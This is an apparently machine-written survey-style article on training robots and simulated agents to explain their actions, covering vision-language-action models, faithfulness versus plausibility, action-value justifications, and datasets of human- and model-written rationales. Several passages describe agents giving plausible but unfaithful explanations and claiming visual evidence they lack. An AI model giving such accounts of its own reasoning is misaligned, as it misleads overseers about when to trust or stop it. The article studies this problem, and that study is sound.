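# Training embodied agents to explain their actions, and whether the explanations earn human trust

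## What it means for an agent to explain an action

An embodied agent perceives a scene and acts in it. It can be a robot arm clearing a table, a self-driving car or a simulated character. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a simulated agent that plays in virtual worlds and can act, reason and hold a dialogue at the same time. Researchers train some embodied agents to announce their next move in a sentence, or to explain in a few sentences why that move is the best one available. People may then use what the agent says to supervise it, find its faults, or decide how far to rely on it. For these uses, an explanation should sound right, be true of the agent, and help people rely on the agent in the right cases. Meeting one of these requirements does not guarantee meeting the others.

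*Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2021) defines an embodied agent's explainability as its ability to give information about its inner workings, so that an observer can infer how or why it behaves as it does. The definition covers gaze and movement as well as words. A sentence that fits the action meets the definition only if it also gives information about what went on inside the agent.

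### Observations, actions and policies

An agent works in a loop. At each step it receives an observation, usually a camera image and sometimes readings from its own joints. It outputs an action, which is a command to motors or to the controls of a simulation. The action changes the scene, a new observation arrives, and the loop repeats. The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. Hong and Ren (2026), in *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation*, write one step of the loop as

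$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_{\leq t}, c)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $c$ is the task (for example, a typed instruction), $\tau_{\leq t}$ is the record of everything the agent has observed and done so far, and $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable parameters. The policy gives each possible action a probability, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. Chance can therefore be part of an accurate explanation of an action, although many systems remove it by always taking the most probable action.

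### From camera images to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a model already trained on images and text. It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open model of that name for robot arms, with a design simple enough to follow from end to end.

The model receives one image of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into 256 patches. Two networks called image encoders each summarise every patch as a list of numbers. One encoder is better at capturing spatial detail and the other at recognising what things are. A small network called a projector then converts the joined lists into the format in which a language model represents words. The language model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, receives the image patches and the words of the instruction as a single sequence. As language models ordinarily do, it predicts the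 next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it.

The tokens it predicts, however, stand for movement. Each command to the arm is seven numbers. The designers split the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary to represent those bins. If one of the numbers covered a range of ten centimetres, each bin would be about 0.4 millimetres wide. The model emits seven such tokens, a fixed decoding step turns them back into numbers, and the arm moves. This happens about six times a second on one high-end consumer graphics card.

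Newer VLAs often use flow matching to produce movement instead. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, call it the current default in frontier systems. The vision-language model extracts features from the image and the instruction, and a separate action expert turns random noise into a short sequence of future actions. In *π_RL* (2025), training mixes a real action sequence $A$ with noise $\epsilon$ to get $\tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, where $\tau$ ranges from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real actions). The network learns which way to push the mixture to recover the real actions. When the robot runs, the network starts from pure noise and follows those pushes.

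Neither design yields an explanation by itself. OpenVLA's seven tokens contain no words, and its training loss is computed only on the action tokens. When a flow-matching VLA also produces text, different parts of the network output the text and the movements, so the builder has to make them agree and then check that they do.

### Learning from examples and learning from scores

Supervised fine-tuning is imitation. Starting from a model that has already learned from general data, the builder collects demonstrations, usually recordings of a person controlling the robot, and adjusts the parameters to shrink what *Beyond Imitation* (2026) calls the discrepancy between predicted and expert actions. For OpenVLA the loss on one example, the number that training tries to reduce, is

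$$-\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7}\log p_\theta(s_j \mid s_{<j}, o, c)$$

where $s_j$ is the $j$-th action token in the demonstration, $s_{<j}$ the tokens before it, $o$ the image and $c$ the instruction. A correct token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.9 adds 0.11, so training pushes probability towards whatever the demonstrator did. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, point to the known weakness of the method: small departures from the expert's path accumulate until the robot is in situations that the examples never covered.

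The same calculation applies to words. If a person has written "take the glass first, it could fall" beside a recorded action, fine-tuning raises the probability of those words given that image. The loss does not depend on how the agent chose the action, so a model can reach a very low loss on its explanations without reporting anything about itself.

Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a score. The agent tries something, a person or a program or another model scores the result, and training raises the chance of outputs that score well. In the common form that Liu and colleagues set out, simplified here to a policy that sees only the latest observation, the loss is

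$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, c)\Big]$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better action $a_t$ turned out than expected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many attempts. Reducing the loss makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The method applies as easily to text as to movement. What the agent learns depends on what the score measures, so scoring explanations by whether people like them will produce likeable explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) hypothesizes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which takes its scores from people's judgements, may work against truthful self-explanation for this reason.

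### Four kinds of statement

Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear a table. A glass stands near the edge and a mug stands in the middle, and the arm reaches for the glass. Four different sentences could accompany the movement:

- A description of the scene: "There is a glass near the edge of the table and a mug in the middle."
- An intent caption, which announces the action and gives no reason: "I am about to pick up the glass."
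- A rationale, which gives the sort of reason a person might give: "I am taking the glass first because someone could knock it off."
- A justification, which states why the action is right or better than the alternatives: "Starting with the glass has an estimated 95% chance of clearing the table with nothing broken, against 80% for starting with the mug."

The last two overlap, since a rationale is a justification worded as a person would word it. It doesn't have to report how the agent decided. Most people wouldn't say the sentence with the percentages, and it is useful only if the agent really computed such estimates. That sentence is also a contrastive explanation, because it names the option the agent didn't choose.

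*Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) shows how a rationale can come from outside the agent. Its prompt tells a language model that a robot has already completed a household task and asks for the reasoning that justifies each action. The model must write each reason before its action, so the text reads like deliberation even though the actions came before the reasons. Human explanations may be similar. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) discusses the view that they are stories, composed afterwards, that plausibly justify what we did.

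Wallkötter and colleagues make a similar division, writing that an embodied agent should be able to explain its reasoning, its view of the environment and its plans. Because they ask for the agent's own view, an accurate description of the table, the simplest of the four sentences, may not be enough. If it comes from a separate captioning model, it may reveal nothing about what the policy picked up from the image.

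### Plausible, grounded and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They were writing about language software. For an agent in a physical or simulated scene, grounding also matters, which is whether the explanation's claims about the scene are true.

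*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some authors use "faithfulness" for agreement with the input, others use it for agreement with the model's own decision-making, and many researchers confuse the two. Agreement with the input is close to grounding, and it deserves a separate name because it is checked differently. Anyone can compare a claim about the glass with a photograph of the table, but a photograph can't show how the network made its decision.

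In the example of the arm and the glass, the policy could have learned to start with the leftmost object because the people who recorded the demonstrations always happened to do so. If the glass is leftmost, the arm takes it first, and the accompanying text reads "because it is near the edge and could fall". That explanation is plausible, and it is grounded because the glass is near the edge. But it is unfaithful, because the policy selected the glass for being leftmost. If the glass were moved to a safe spot but remained leftmost, the arm would still take it first. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which deals with tasks that combine images and language, makes the general point that a plausible and objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by a different line of reasoning.

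Other combinations are possible. "Because it is the leftmost object" would be faithful and grounded, but most people would think it a poor reason. If the policy gave full glasses priority and mistook an empty glass for a full one, "because it is full" would be faithful but false about the scene.

The training described above can easily produce unfaithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations, and observe that plausibility is the main property of its output and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Reading the explanations more carefully does not show whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation, and that for the same reason nobody can write the correct answers for a model to train on.

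A policy's design occasionally rules out a reason. OpenVLA conditions only on the current image and the instruction, so "because the drawer stuck a minute ago" cannot be why it acted unless the stuck drawer left some trace in the image. In most cases the builder has to test the explanation, for instance by changing the stated reason and observing whether the action changes. All such tests are indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the process, so nearly all explanations would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

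### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, while trust is something a person places in it. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes trustworthiness as the property that makes trust in an agent well placed, through attributes such as its capacities, reliability and safety. Trust depends on these attributes but also on the person and the situation, so neither trust nor trustworthiness can be used to measure the other. A mismatch between them results in overtrust or undertrust. Calibrated trust means relying on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong. Mazzola and colleagues prefer a similar term, "justified trust", meaning confidence in a machine whose abilities match people's expectations and which communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour.

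Higher trust is the wrong target for explanations, although it motivates some of the research that Wallkötter and colleagues review. Suppose a robot arm proposes 100 moves, ten of them mistakes, and a supervisor can stop any move. If the arm's explanations persuade her to allow all 100, her trust is as high as possible, but every mistake gets through. If the explanations instead lead her to stop eight of the mistakes, and three good moves by accident, she trusts the arm less and allows only 89 moves, but she supervises it far better because only two mistakes get through.

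Plausible but unfaithful explanations are dangerous because they distort a person's mental model, which is their understanding of how the agent decides and when it will fail. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such an explanation may deceive a user into believing that a model follows a rationale when it does not. Someone who has read that the arm takes the glass because the glass could fall will expect the arm to rescue a vase at the right-hand edge of the table, but it will take whatever is on the left.

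An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that explains its answers by highlighting random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users do better because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, yet the highlights misrepresent how the system decided. A faithful explanation can also fail to help. Mazzola and colleagues caution that a system that reveals too much can overwhelm its users, and a faithful account can't protect anyone who has no time to read it. The effect of explanations on reliance therefore needs to be tested separately, with people.

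### The order of the work

The builder of such an agent first decides what an explanation must contain, including whether it must compare the chosen action with others. People or models can then write example explanations for training. The builder chooses whether the agent learns to explain an action before, during or after it, and may use reinforcement learning to make the explanation match the scene and the movement, or design the network so that the decision has to pass through the explanation. Evaluation involves scoring what the explanation says, then checking whether the stated reason drove the action. Someone must also decide when the agent should speak and how much it should say. Finally, tests with people show whether they rely on the agent when it is right and stop it when it is wrong.

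## Saying why one action is better than the others

To show that an action is the best one available, an agent's explanation has to state or imply something about the actions the agent did not take. For example, "The way ahead is clear" does not justify going ahead if the way to the left is also clear and is shorter.

### Action values

Planning and reinforcement learning share a quantity that makes the comparison exact. The return is the total reward that an agent collects from now on, with costs counted as negative rewards. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies Bellman's equation:

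$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, later rewards count for less. An action is optimal when no other action in that state has a higher value. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) therefore treats explaining a decision as explaining why the chosen action has the highest expected utility, its term for value.

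### A box in the way

In this invented example, a box blocks a robot's way to a door, and each step gives a reward of −1. The robot can reach the door in 7 steps by pushing the box, 10 by going around to the left, or 14 by going around to the right. Without discounting, the values of these actions are −7, −10 and −14, so the robot pushes. If the box is too heavy to move, the robot wastes one step on the failed push and then goes left, taking 11 steps in total.

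| Action | Value if the box is light | Value if the box is too heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box | −7 | −11 |
| Go left | −10 | −10 |
| Go right | −14 | −14 |

A fact belongs in the explanation if changing it and recomputing the values changes which action is best. Making the box heavy makes going left the best action, so "the box is light" belongs. Repainting the wall changes no value, so the colour of the wall does not belong, however accurately the robot describes it. Some facts affect a value and still don't belong. For example, if the route to the right took 12 steps instead of 14, the value of going right would change, but pushing would still be the best action.

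A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?", so which fact matters also depends on the alternative the listener has in mind. "Because the box is light" is a good answer to "why didn't you go left?" If the question is "why didn't you go right?", the better answer is the length of that route, because pushing beats going right even when the box won't move (−11 against −14).

The robot may not know the weight of the box. If it gives the box a probability $p$ of being light, then

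$$Q(\text{push}) = -7p - 11(1-p) = 4p - 11$$

and pushing beats going left whenever $p$ is above 0.25. At $p = 0.4$ the robot thinks the box is probably too heavy, and pushing is still the best action, with a value of −9.4. "Because the box is light" would then misreport what the robot believes. The right reason is that a successful push saves three steps and a failed one wastes only one.

An agent can also say how its beliefs would have to change before it chose differently: "I would have gone left if I had thought the chance of moving the box was below 25%." Stein's *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* produces such counterfactual explanations for agents that cannot yet see their whole surroundings. A neural network estimates quantities that a person can understand, such as the likelihood that exploring in some direction will reach the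 unseen goal, and a planner uses them in a variant of Bellman's equation to choose an action. The explanation reports changes to these same quantities. *Embodied Navigation with Auxiliary Task of Action Description Prediction* (2025) describes the wording of these explanations as rule-based and fill-in-the-blank.

### Choosing among the facts that matter

The test of changing a fact still accepts too many causes. The robot would not push the box if its motors were broken or if the floor were wet, but someone asking why it pushed the box would not want to hear that its motors work. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a psychological model of how people select causes. According to this model, people prefer a cause that occurs together with the event across similar situations.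 For example, when a drunk driver hits a tree, people cite the drinking more readily than the tree. In similar drives, whether there is a crash depends on whether the driver is drunk, and a drunk driver would have crashed even without that tree.

In the box example, the model implies that the best reason to give depends on what usually varies. If boxes in the warehouse differ in weight, the robot should mention that this one is light. If every box is light, but the left-hand route is often only five steps long because a door is open, the robot should mention that the door is closed.

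Khan and colleagues approach the selection differently, by asking how little an explanation can include and still prove its point. They work with systems that recommend actions, and they rewrite the value of the best action as a sum over outcomes:

$$V = \sum_i \lambda_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward attached to outcome $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the number of times the system expects to reach it. Each product can fill a template sentence, for example that this action is likely to lead to the outcome about $\lambda_i$ times, more than any other action would. Such sentences can be true of bad actions too. An action may be the likeliest of all to reach one valuable outcome and still be worth less overall.

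Khan and colleagues therefore call a set of terms $E$ sufficient only if it beats every alternative $a'$ with each omitted term counted at its lowest possible reward:

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \lambda_i r_i^{\min} > Q(s,a')$$

The explanation is minimal if no smaller set is enough. Suppose a degree has two requirements, each worth 10 if the student meets it and 0 otherwise. The recommended courses give a 90% chance of meeting the first and a 60% chance of meeting the second, so they are worth 9 + 6 = 15. If the next-best courses are worth 8, the explanation only has to cite the first requirement, because 9 is more than 8 even if the second contributes nothing. If the next-best courses are worth 12, the explanation has to cite both.

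No sufficient explanation exists for an action that isn't optimal. A text generator trained on example sentences lacks this valuable guarantee.

The method kept explanations short in the two applications that Khan and colleagues tried. One recommended university courses, using a model built from the records of 14,000 students. Of its 182 explanations, 134 needed one term and 48 needed two, out of a possible four. The other helped people with dementia to wash their hands, and all 382 of its explanations needed between two and six terms out of a possible 19. In the course application, a longer explanation usually meant a closer decision, as the value of the competing action averaged 46% of the best value where one term was enough and 81% where the explanation took two.

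To do this, the system needs the probability and reward of every result of each action. Its explanations also describe an action's result but omit the current facts that cause it. For the box, the explanation would be that pushing gets the robot to the door soonest. But a person who wants to predict when the robot will go left instead of pushing needs to be told about the box's weight.

### Justifying actions from images: THOR-EAE

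A robot with a camera rarely has such a complete model of its surroundings, but it could learn from images paired with explanations of the best action. THOR-EAE (Embodied Action Explanation), a dataset made for this purpose, contains over 840,000 first-person images from AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor rooms with objects that an agent can move. Each image has a label for the optimal action and a sentence explaining it.

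The dataset paper distinguishes justifying an action from the older task of explaining why a picture shows a certain object. A sentence that justifies an action needs to show why that action is better than the others. The agent also needs to understand the scene's layout, because it has to move through the room and shift things in it.

To make annotation efficient, they developed a decision criterion based on the layout of the scene and the attributes of the actions. In the box example, the layout would include the two detours, and one attribute of pushing could be whether the box will move. Like the action values above, such a criterion identifies the best action and supplies the reason. The annotations can be only as good as the criterion. A criterion that favoured pushing every small box would label a push as optimal even for a small box full of books, and would attach a false reason to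 it.

The builders also propose a model that learns to justify actions, using a graph neural network to represent how an obstacle relates to its surroundings. An earlier system, *Learning to Act Properly* (2017), shows how such a network can work. Each object in a photograph becomes a node in a graph and starts with a list of numbers that describes what it is. Neighbouring nodes then repeatedly exchange messages and update their lists, so the numbers for a chair can reflect the person sitting on it. From the final lists, the system predicts whether an action is appropriate for each object, and a language network generates an explanation and a probable consequence. Crowd workers wrote the example explanations for cases in which someone should not take the action, so the examples show how to rule an action out but not how to rank the actions that remain.

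The THOR-EAE model uses its chosen action to help generate the justification, which should keep the two in agreement. But if it chooses the wrong action, the sentence generator has to generate a justification for that action, and the model has no check like Khan and colleagues' sufficiency condition to prevent this.

The builders report that their experiments show the dataset is challenging and the model is effective. A model that reproduces the annotated sentences has learned which reasons go with which scenes under the criterion. It may still choose its actions on some other basis, like the arm in the previous section, which took whichever object was leftmost.

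### Answers that appeal to rules

Sometimes an action is best because the alternatives would break a rule. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated robot that shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one. It could physically walk out without paying, but it has a rule against stealing as well as a rule to bring back both items.

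The system states both rules in temporal logic, a notation for what happens over time in which **G** means "always" and **F** means "eventually":

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{leave} \wedge \text{holding}(o) \wedge \neg\text{bought}(o))$$

$$\mathbf{F}\,(\text{leave} \wedge \text{holding}(o))$$

The first formula forbids the robot from ever leaving while holding an object $o$ that it has not bought. The second requires it to leave holding the object. The cost of violating a rule is the number of objects for which the rule is broken. The rule against stealing has the higher priority, so no gain on the other rule can make up for breaking it. The robot's main options compare as follows.

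| Course of action | Objects stolen | Wanted objects left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and take both | 1 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The robot minimizes the first column before it considers the second. Rules of equal priority work more like the costs in the box example, because the designer weights them and the robot trades them off against each other.

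When someone asks a "why" question, the system first checks whether the thing asked about happened. If the person asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it answers that it bought the glasses. The system then checks whether anything else was possible. If the person asks why the robot didn't buy everything, it answers that this was impossible. If there was an alternative, the system constructs a course of action in which the thing asked about does not happen, and compares its violations with those of what the robot did.

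When a person asks the robot why it did not leave with everything, it replies that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. The person can then ask how it would have left with everything, which rules it would have broken, and why that would have been worse. The robot answers the last question by saying that leaving with glasses it has not paid for is worse than leaving without the watch.

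The comparison can also end in a tie. When someone asks why the robot bought the glasses, it answers that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules. If asked how, it describes buying the watch instead. The robot has no reason to prefer the glasses and does not make one up. A generator trained on data in which every action comes with a reason would have no examples of this answer.

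A later paper, *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020), describes the planner behind these answers. The planner supports them with "minimal evidence", the smallest set of facts, each tied to a moment in time, that proves a rule was violated. In a version of the shop with one object for sale, three facts about a single moment prove a theft: the robot has left, it is holding the object, and it has not bought it. Whether the robot could have afforded the object is left out, as the colour of the wall was.

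Producing these answers requires an unusual amount of information. The planner needs the rules, their priorities, and the exact effects of every action. The explanation method assumes that outcomes don't depend on chance, since otherwise one alternative action could lead to many outcomes and the system would have to describe them all. On a poster about the planner, Kasenberg and colleagues also list inefficiency as a problem and call the planner impractical for nontrivial domains.

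Kasenberg and colleagues tested the shopping dialogues on 89 people recruited online, who read transcripts and rated their agreement with three statements. One group read the system's full answers. A second read vague answers, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules, without details. The third read answers with the right content but stilted wording that copied the logical formulas. People who read the full answers agreed more strongly than either other group that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it makes decisions. They also trusted the robot more than readers of the stilted version did, but the difference in trust between the full and vague versions was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.06). Participants rated how well they felt they understood the robot, but they were not asked to predict what it would do next.

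### Policies without action values

A vision-language-action model trained by imitation assigns probabilities to actions but has no action values or explicit rules. Suppose it faces the box and gives pushing a probability of 0.80, going left 0.15 and going right 0.05. These numbers reflect what demonstrators tended to do in similar scenes. You can't tell from them that going left would take three more steps, or that a failed push would waste one. An explanation that going left "would take longer" may be true, but the policy has computed nothing that supports it.

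Reinforcement learning comes closer, because the advantage used in training measures how much better an action turned out than expected. If the robot always pushes light boxes, the expected return in that position is −7, so going left has an advantage of −3. But the finished policy can run without these estimates. A builder who wants comparisons has to keep the part of the system that produces them and train it on enough examples of the alternatives, because an estimate for going right is unreliable if the robot has rarely gone right.

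Another approach is to include the comparison in the training text. *EgoLAP* (2026) does this for robot manipulation, using a prompt that asks for labels to train a vision-language-action model. The labeller receives the camera images, the robot's recent history and its next movement. Its label for each step must include a sentence giving the reason for the motion and an "alternative-motion diagnostic". The result has the form of a contrastive explanation, but the prompt supplies no values for the alternatives, so the labeller has to infer the comparison from the images.

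A simulator can supply some of what is missing. In AXIS, a system by Gyevnár and colleagues, a language model examines a driving scene before explaining it. The model can instruct the simulator to remove a vehicle, add one, make a vehicle act differently, or report what a vehicle was doing at a given time. It receives the result and can query the simulator again, for up to ten rounds.

In one scenario, a car cuts in front of another and brakes to turn right, and the second car moves to the left lane. The model can simulate the second car staying in its lane, which makes the drive less safe and less efficient. It can also simulate the scene without the first car, in which case the second has no need to change lanes. Without the simulator, the explanation was generic, did not compare the lane change with an alternative, and wrongly attributed it to the first car moving ahead and creating space.

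Across ten scenarios and five language models, access to the simulator raised the rated correctness of explanations by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. This evidence is limited because another language model gave the ratings, no people took part, and the uncertainty on most of the scores was around 0.3 points. Gyevnár and colleagues also reported the best-rated round for each AXIS explanation, which gave AXIS an advantage over the version without a simulator.

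AXIS did poorly when another driver behaved irrationally. The language models never queried the simulator about what would happen in that case, seemingly because they treated all drivers as sensible. A simulator can show the consequences of an alternative only after something has proposed it.

Even an explanation based on a correct simulation justifies the action by its consequences. Gyevnár and colleagues note that their formal account is not immediately suited to explaining a policy's inner workings. An AXIS explanation can therefore give a sound reason for a lane change and still be unfaithful to how the policy chose it.

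## Collecting explanations to train on

An agent that learns to explain from examples needs recordings of actions paired with written reasons. Robot and driving recordings seldom include reasons because the people who made them were occupied with the controls, so someone has to add them, usually afterwards. A person can watch the recording and write the reasons, or a language model can write them at far lower cost per example. In both cases, a labeller that knows how the recording ends can write reasons that are influenced by that knowledge.

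### People explaining what they watch

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) introduced an early dataset of this kind, BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation). It contains more than 77 hours of human driving in 6,984 dashcam videos, each about 40 seconds long. The builders used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to recruit workers who knew US driving rules. The workers watched the videos and imagined that they were driving instructors. According to *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023), they wrote what the car did in one text box and the reason in another, and recorded when it happened. For a car stopping at a junction, the first box might contain "The car slows to a stop" and the second "because the light ahead is red". The dataset has over 26,000 such actions, nearly four per video.

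A builder can use the first box to teach intent captions and the second to teach rationales. *X-Blocks* (2026) joined the two parts in a processed version of the dataset with 16,392 explanations. The joined pairs averaged 13.8 words, which is enough to give an action and one cause but leaves little room to compare that action with an alternative.

*To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) rejected BDD-X as a source of clips because many of its videos, such as drives along a highway, contain no moment worth explaining. An agent trained on such clips would get many examples that explain only why the car keeps going straight. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, describes a follow-up dataset, BDD-OIA, whose builders chose complicated scenes and wrote new explanations about the objects that influence the decision.

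A more basic problem is that the workers were not the drivers. If a driver turns left because she lives there, the video doesn't show why, and the worker has to find another reason. The worker can also watch the whole video before writing, and so may say the driver braked for a pedestrian who came into view only after she had braked.

The SAX dataset avoids both problems by recording drivers' spoken commentary as they drive through London, when they know where they are going but not what will happen next. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* used it to test an explanation model. The next section describes a similar think-aloud corpus from players of the video game Frogger. Commentary is harder to collect than descriptions of existing videos, and SAX is small. It has 9.5 hours of driving in 491 sequences and a vocabulary of 34 words, compared with 1,668 for the reasons in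 BDD-X's training data.

For robots that move among pedestrians, Payandeh, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Social-LLaVA*, built a dataset called SNEI (Social robot Navigation via Explainable Interactions). They selected 2,000 scenes by hand from recordings of robots in crowded public places. Annotators then wrote over 40,000 question-answer pairs, about 20 per scene. Some answers are choices from fixed lists, such as how dense the crowd is. The rest are free text of five kinds:

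- Perception describes the people in view, where they are and what they are doing.
- Prediction covers where those people will probably move next.
- Reasoning leads from the first two to a decision, for example that the robot should stop because someone is crossing close in front of it.
- The final action is a command, such as "Stop and wait for clear path".
- The explanation covers what the robot sees, what it does and why.

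The separate answers make faults easier to locate. If a robot waits for someone who is walking away, the builder can check whether the robot misread the scene or mispredicted the person's path.

Payandeh and colleagues used human annotators for SNEI because many machine-generated datasets contain wrong or irrelevant answers. They fine-tuned an open vision-language model on SNEI, and fifteen people rated its answers to 50 questions on a scale of 1 to 5. Its explanations averaged 3.95, compared with 3.66 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3.16 for GPT-4V, two general models of the time that were given only a long prompt with three examples. The raters compared the text with the image, so the scores measure plausibility and some grounding, but not faithfulness.

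Human-written annotations can also be wrong. Each SNEI annotation is based on a single image, which can't show how fast a person is walking. Payandeh and colleagues point out that there may also be several polite ways to behave in a scene, or none that everyone accepts. If one annotator thinks the robot should stop and another thinks it should pass on the right, the annotation "the robot should stop" records one person's preference.

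### A language model explains recorded actions

In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) used the language model GPT-4o to add reasons to recorded play from 3,257 games of ALFWorld, in which an agent does household tasks by typing commands. Their prompt template lists the agent's observations and actions and asks GPT-4o to insert a reason between each observation and the action that follows. In the template's example, the observation is "You see a locked door", the action is "Use key on door", and the reason is that the door is locked and the agent has a key that might open it. The template requires reasons to be brief and relevant, and to use only what the agent had observed up to that step.

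*Think Twice, Act Once* applies the same idea to agents that see images. It starts with runs in two household simulators. The ALFRED benchmark came with about 6,500 expert demonstrations. LangR had none, so the researchers recorded about 10,000 runs of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. These recordings contained actions but no reasons, so the labeller invented every reason attached to them.

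For each run, the prompt gives OpenAI's o3 model the instruction, all the actions, the robot's camera view at each step, and whether each action succeeded. For every step, o3 must describe what remains of the task, give a plan for finishing it, explain why the next part should be done now, and name that part. The prompt is adapted from the one for Embodied Chain-of-Thought, a method covered in a later section.

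Two instructions in the prompt cover information that the labeller has but the robot won't. The labeller may use the whole run to work out the plan, but the text for a given step must not assume anything that happens later. The labeller may also use the success flags, but when it mentions that an action worked or failed, it must attribute this to the image. The second instruction can produce false labels. If the gripper blocks the camera's view of a failed grasp, only the flag shows the failure, but the label will say that the image does. An agent trained on such labels learns to claim visual evidence that it doesn't have.

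Before any labelling, the builders discarded the LangR runs in which the agent failed its task, fewer than 3% of the total. A successful run can still contain bad moves, so they warned the labeller in the prompt that some recorded actions may be poor choices and that it need not justify nonsensical ones. The trained policy can still produce reasons for absurd actions. In one test, after failing to pick up a bowl, it decided to place the bowl on a table to find out whether the bowl was there. It is unclear whether it learned to do this from the labels.

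In *Embodied CoT Distillation From LLM To Off-the-shelf Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) filter the reasons themselves. They ask a language model seven questions about each step of an expert's run, including what the task is, which visible objects matter and what remains to be done. They then ask the model whether the expert's action follows from these answers alone. If it doesn't, they label the step again with different examples in the prompt. The filter catches reasons that contain too little information to support the action. But the seventh question is which action would be most effective now, so the answers usually include the expert's action already, which makes the check easy to pass. In their worked example, the expert goes to the stove burner, and the seventh answer is that moving to the stove burner is most efficient.

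### What leaked information costs

Choudhury and Sodhi tested how much hidden information a teacher model should use when correcting an agent. After the first round of training, a stronger model rewrote the reasons and actions in the agent's failed runs. This teacher had access to every object's location and the best sequence of actions, and was prompted to use this information without revealing it. The success rate was 73.1% when the teacher made minimal use of the information, 91% with moderate use, and 5.22% with excessive use. Because the teacher changed actions as well as reasons, the experiment doesn't isolate the harm done by reasons that reveal hidden information.

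Their theoretical result explains the collapse. If $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that a policy $\pi$ collects over $T$ steps, and $\pi^E$ is the teacher, then training produces at least one policy for which

$$\frac{1}{T}J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{T}J(\pi^E) - H(\pi^E)\big(\epsilon(\pi^E,T) + \gamma(N)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the largest loss a single wrong step can cause, and $\gamma(N)$ is the learning error averaged over $N$ rounds of training. The realizability gap, $\epsilon$, measures how much the teacher's choices differ from the best choices available to an agent without the hidden information.

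Suppose a mug is equally likely to be in the left or the right cabinet. A teacher who knows where it is opens the correct cabinet with probability 1, while an agent without that knowledge can do no better than give each cabinet probability 0.5. The gap on this step is $|1-0.5|+|0-0.5| = 1$, on a scale from 0 to 2, and no amount of training reduces it. In the derivation, an "action" includes both the command and the reason, so the same limit applies to explanations that name the correct cabinet, and an agent trained on them can only guess which cabinet to name.

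### Reasoning from a caption

NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason1* (2025) produces labels on a much larger scale, and mostly has the labelling model work out the next action without giving it the answer. The pipeline cuts recordings of robots, people and vehicles into short clips, each showing one action or subtask. A vision-language model writes a detailed caption for each clip, except for driving clips, which people caption because models tend to get subtle behaviour wrong. The pipeline then adds a question, typically about what the agent will plausibly do next. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that can't process images, receives the caption and the question and writes out its reasoning. Finally, rules clean the text and remove phrases such as "according to the caption", since the trained model will see a video and no caption.

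This produced about 1.2 million reasoning examples for embodied tasks, over three quarters of them from one robotics dataset, RoboVQA. About 700,000 more examples cover physical common sense and simple physics.

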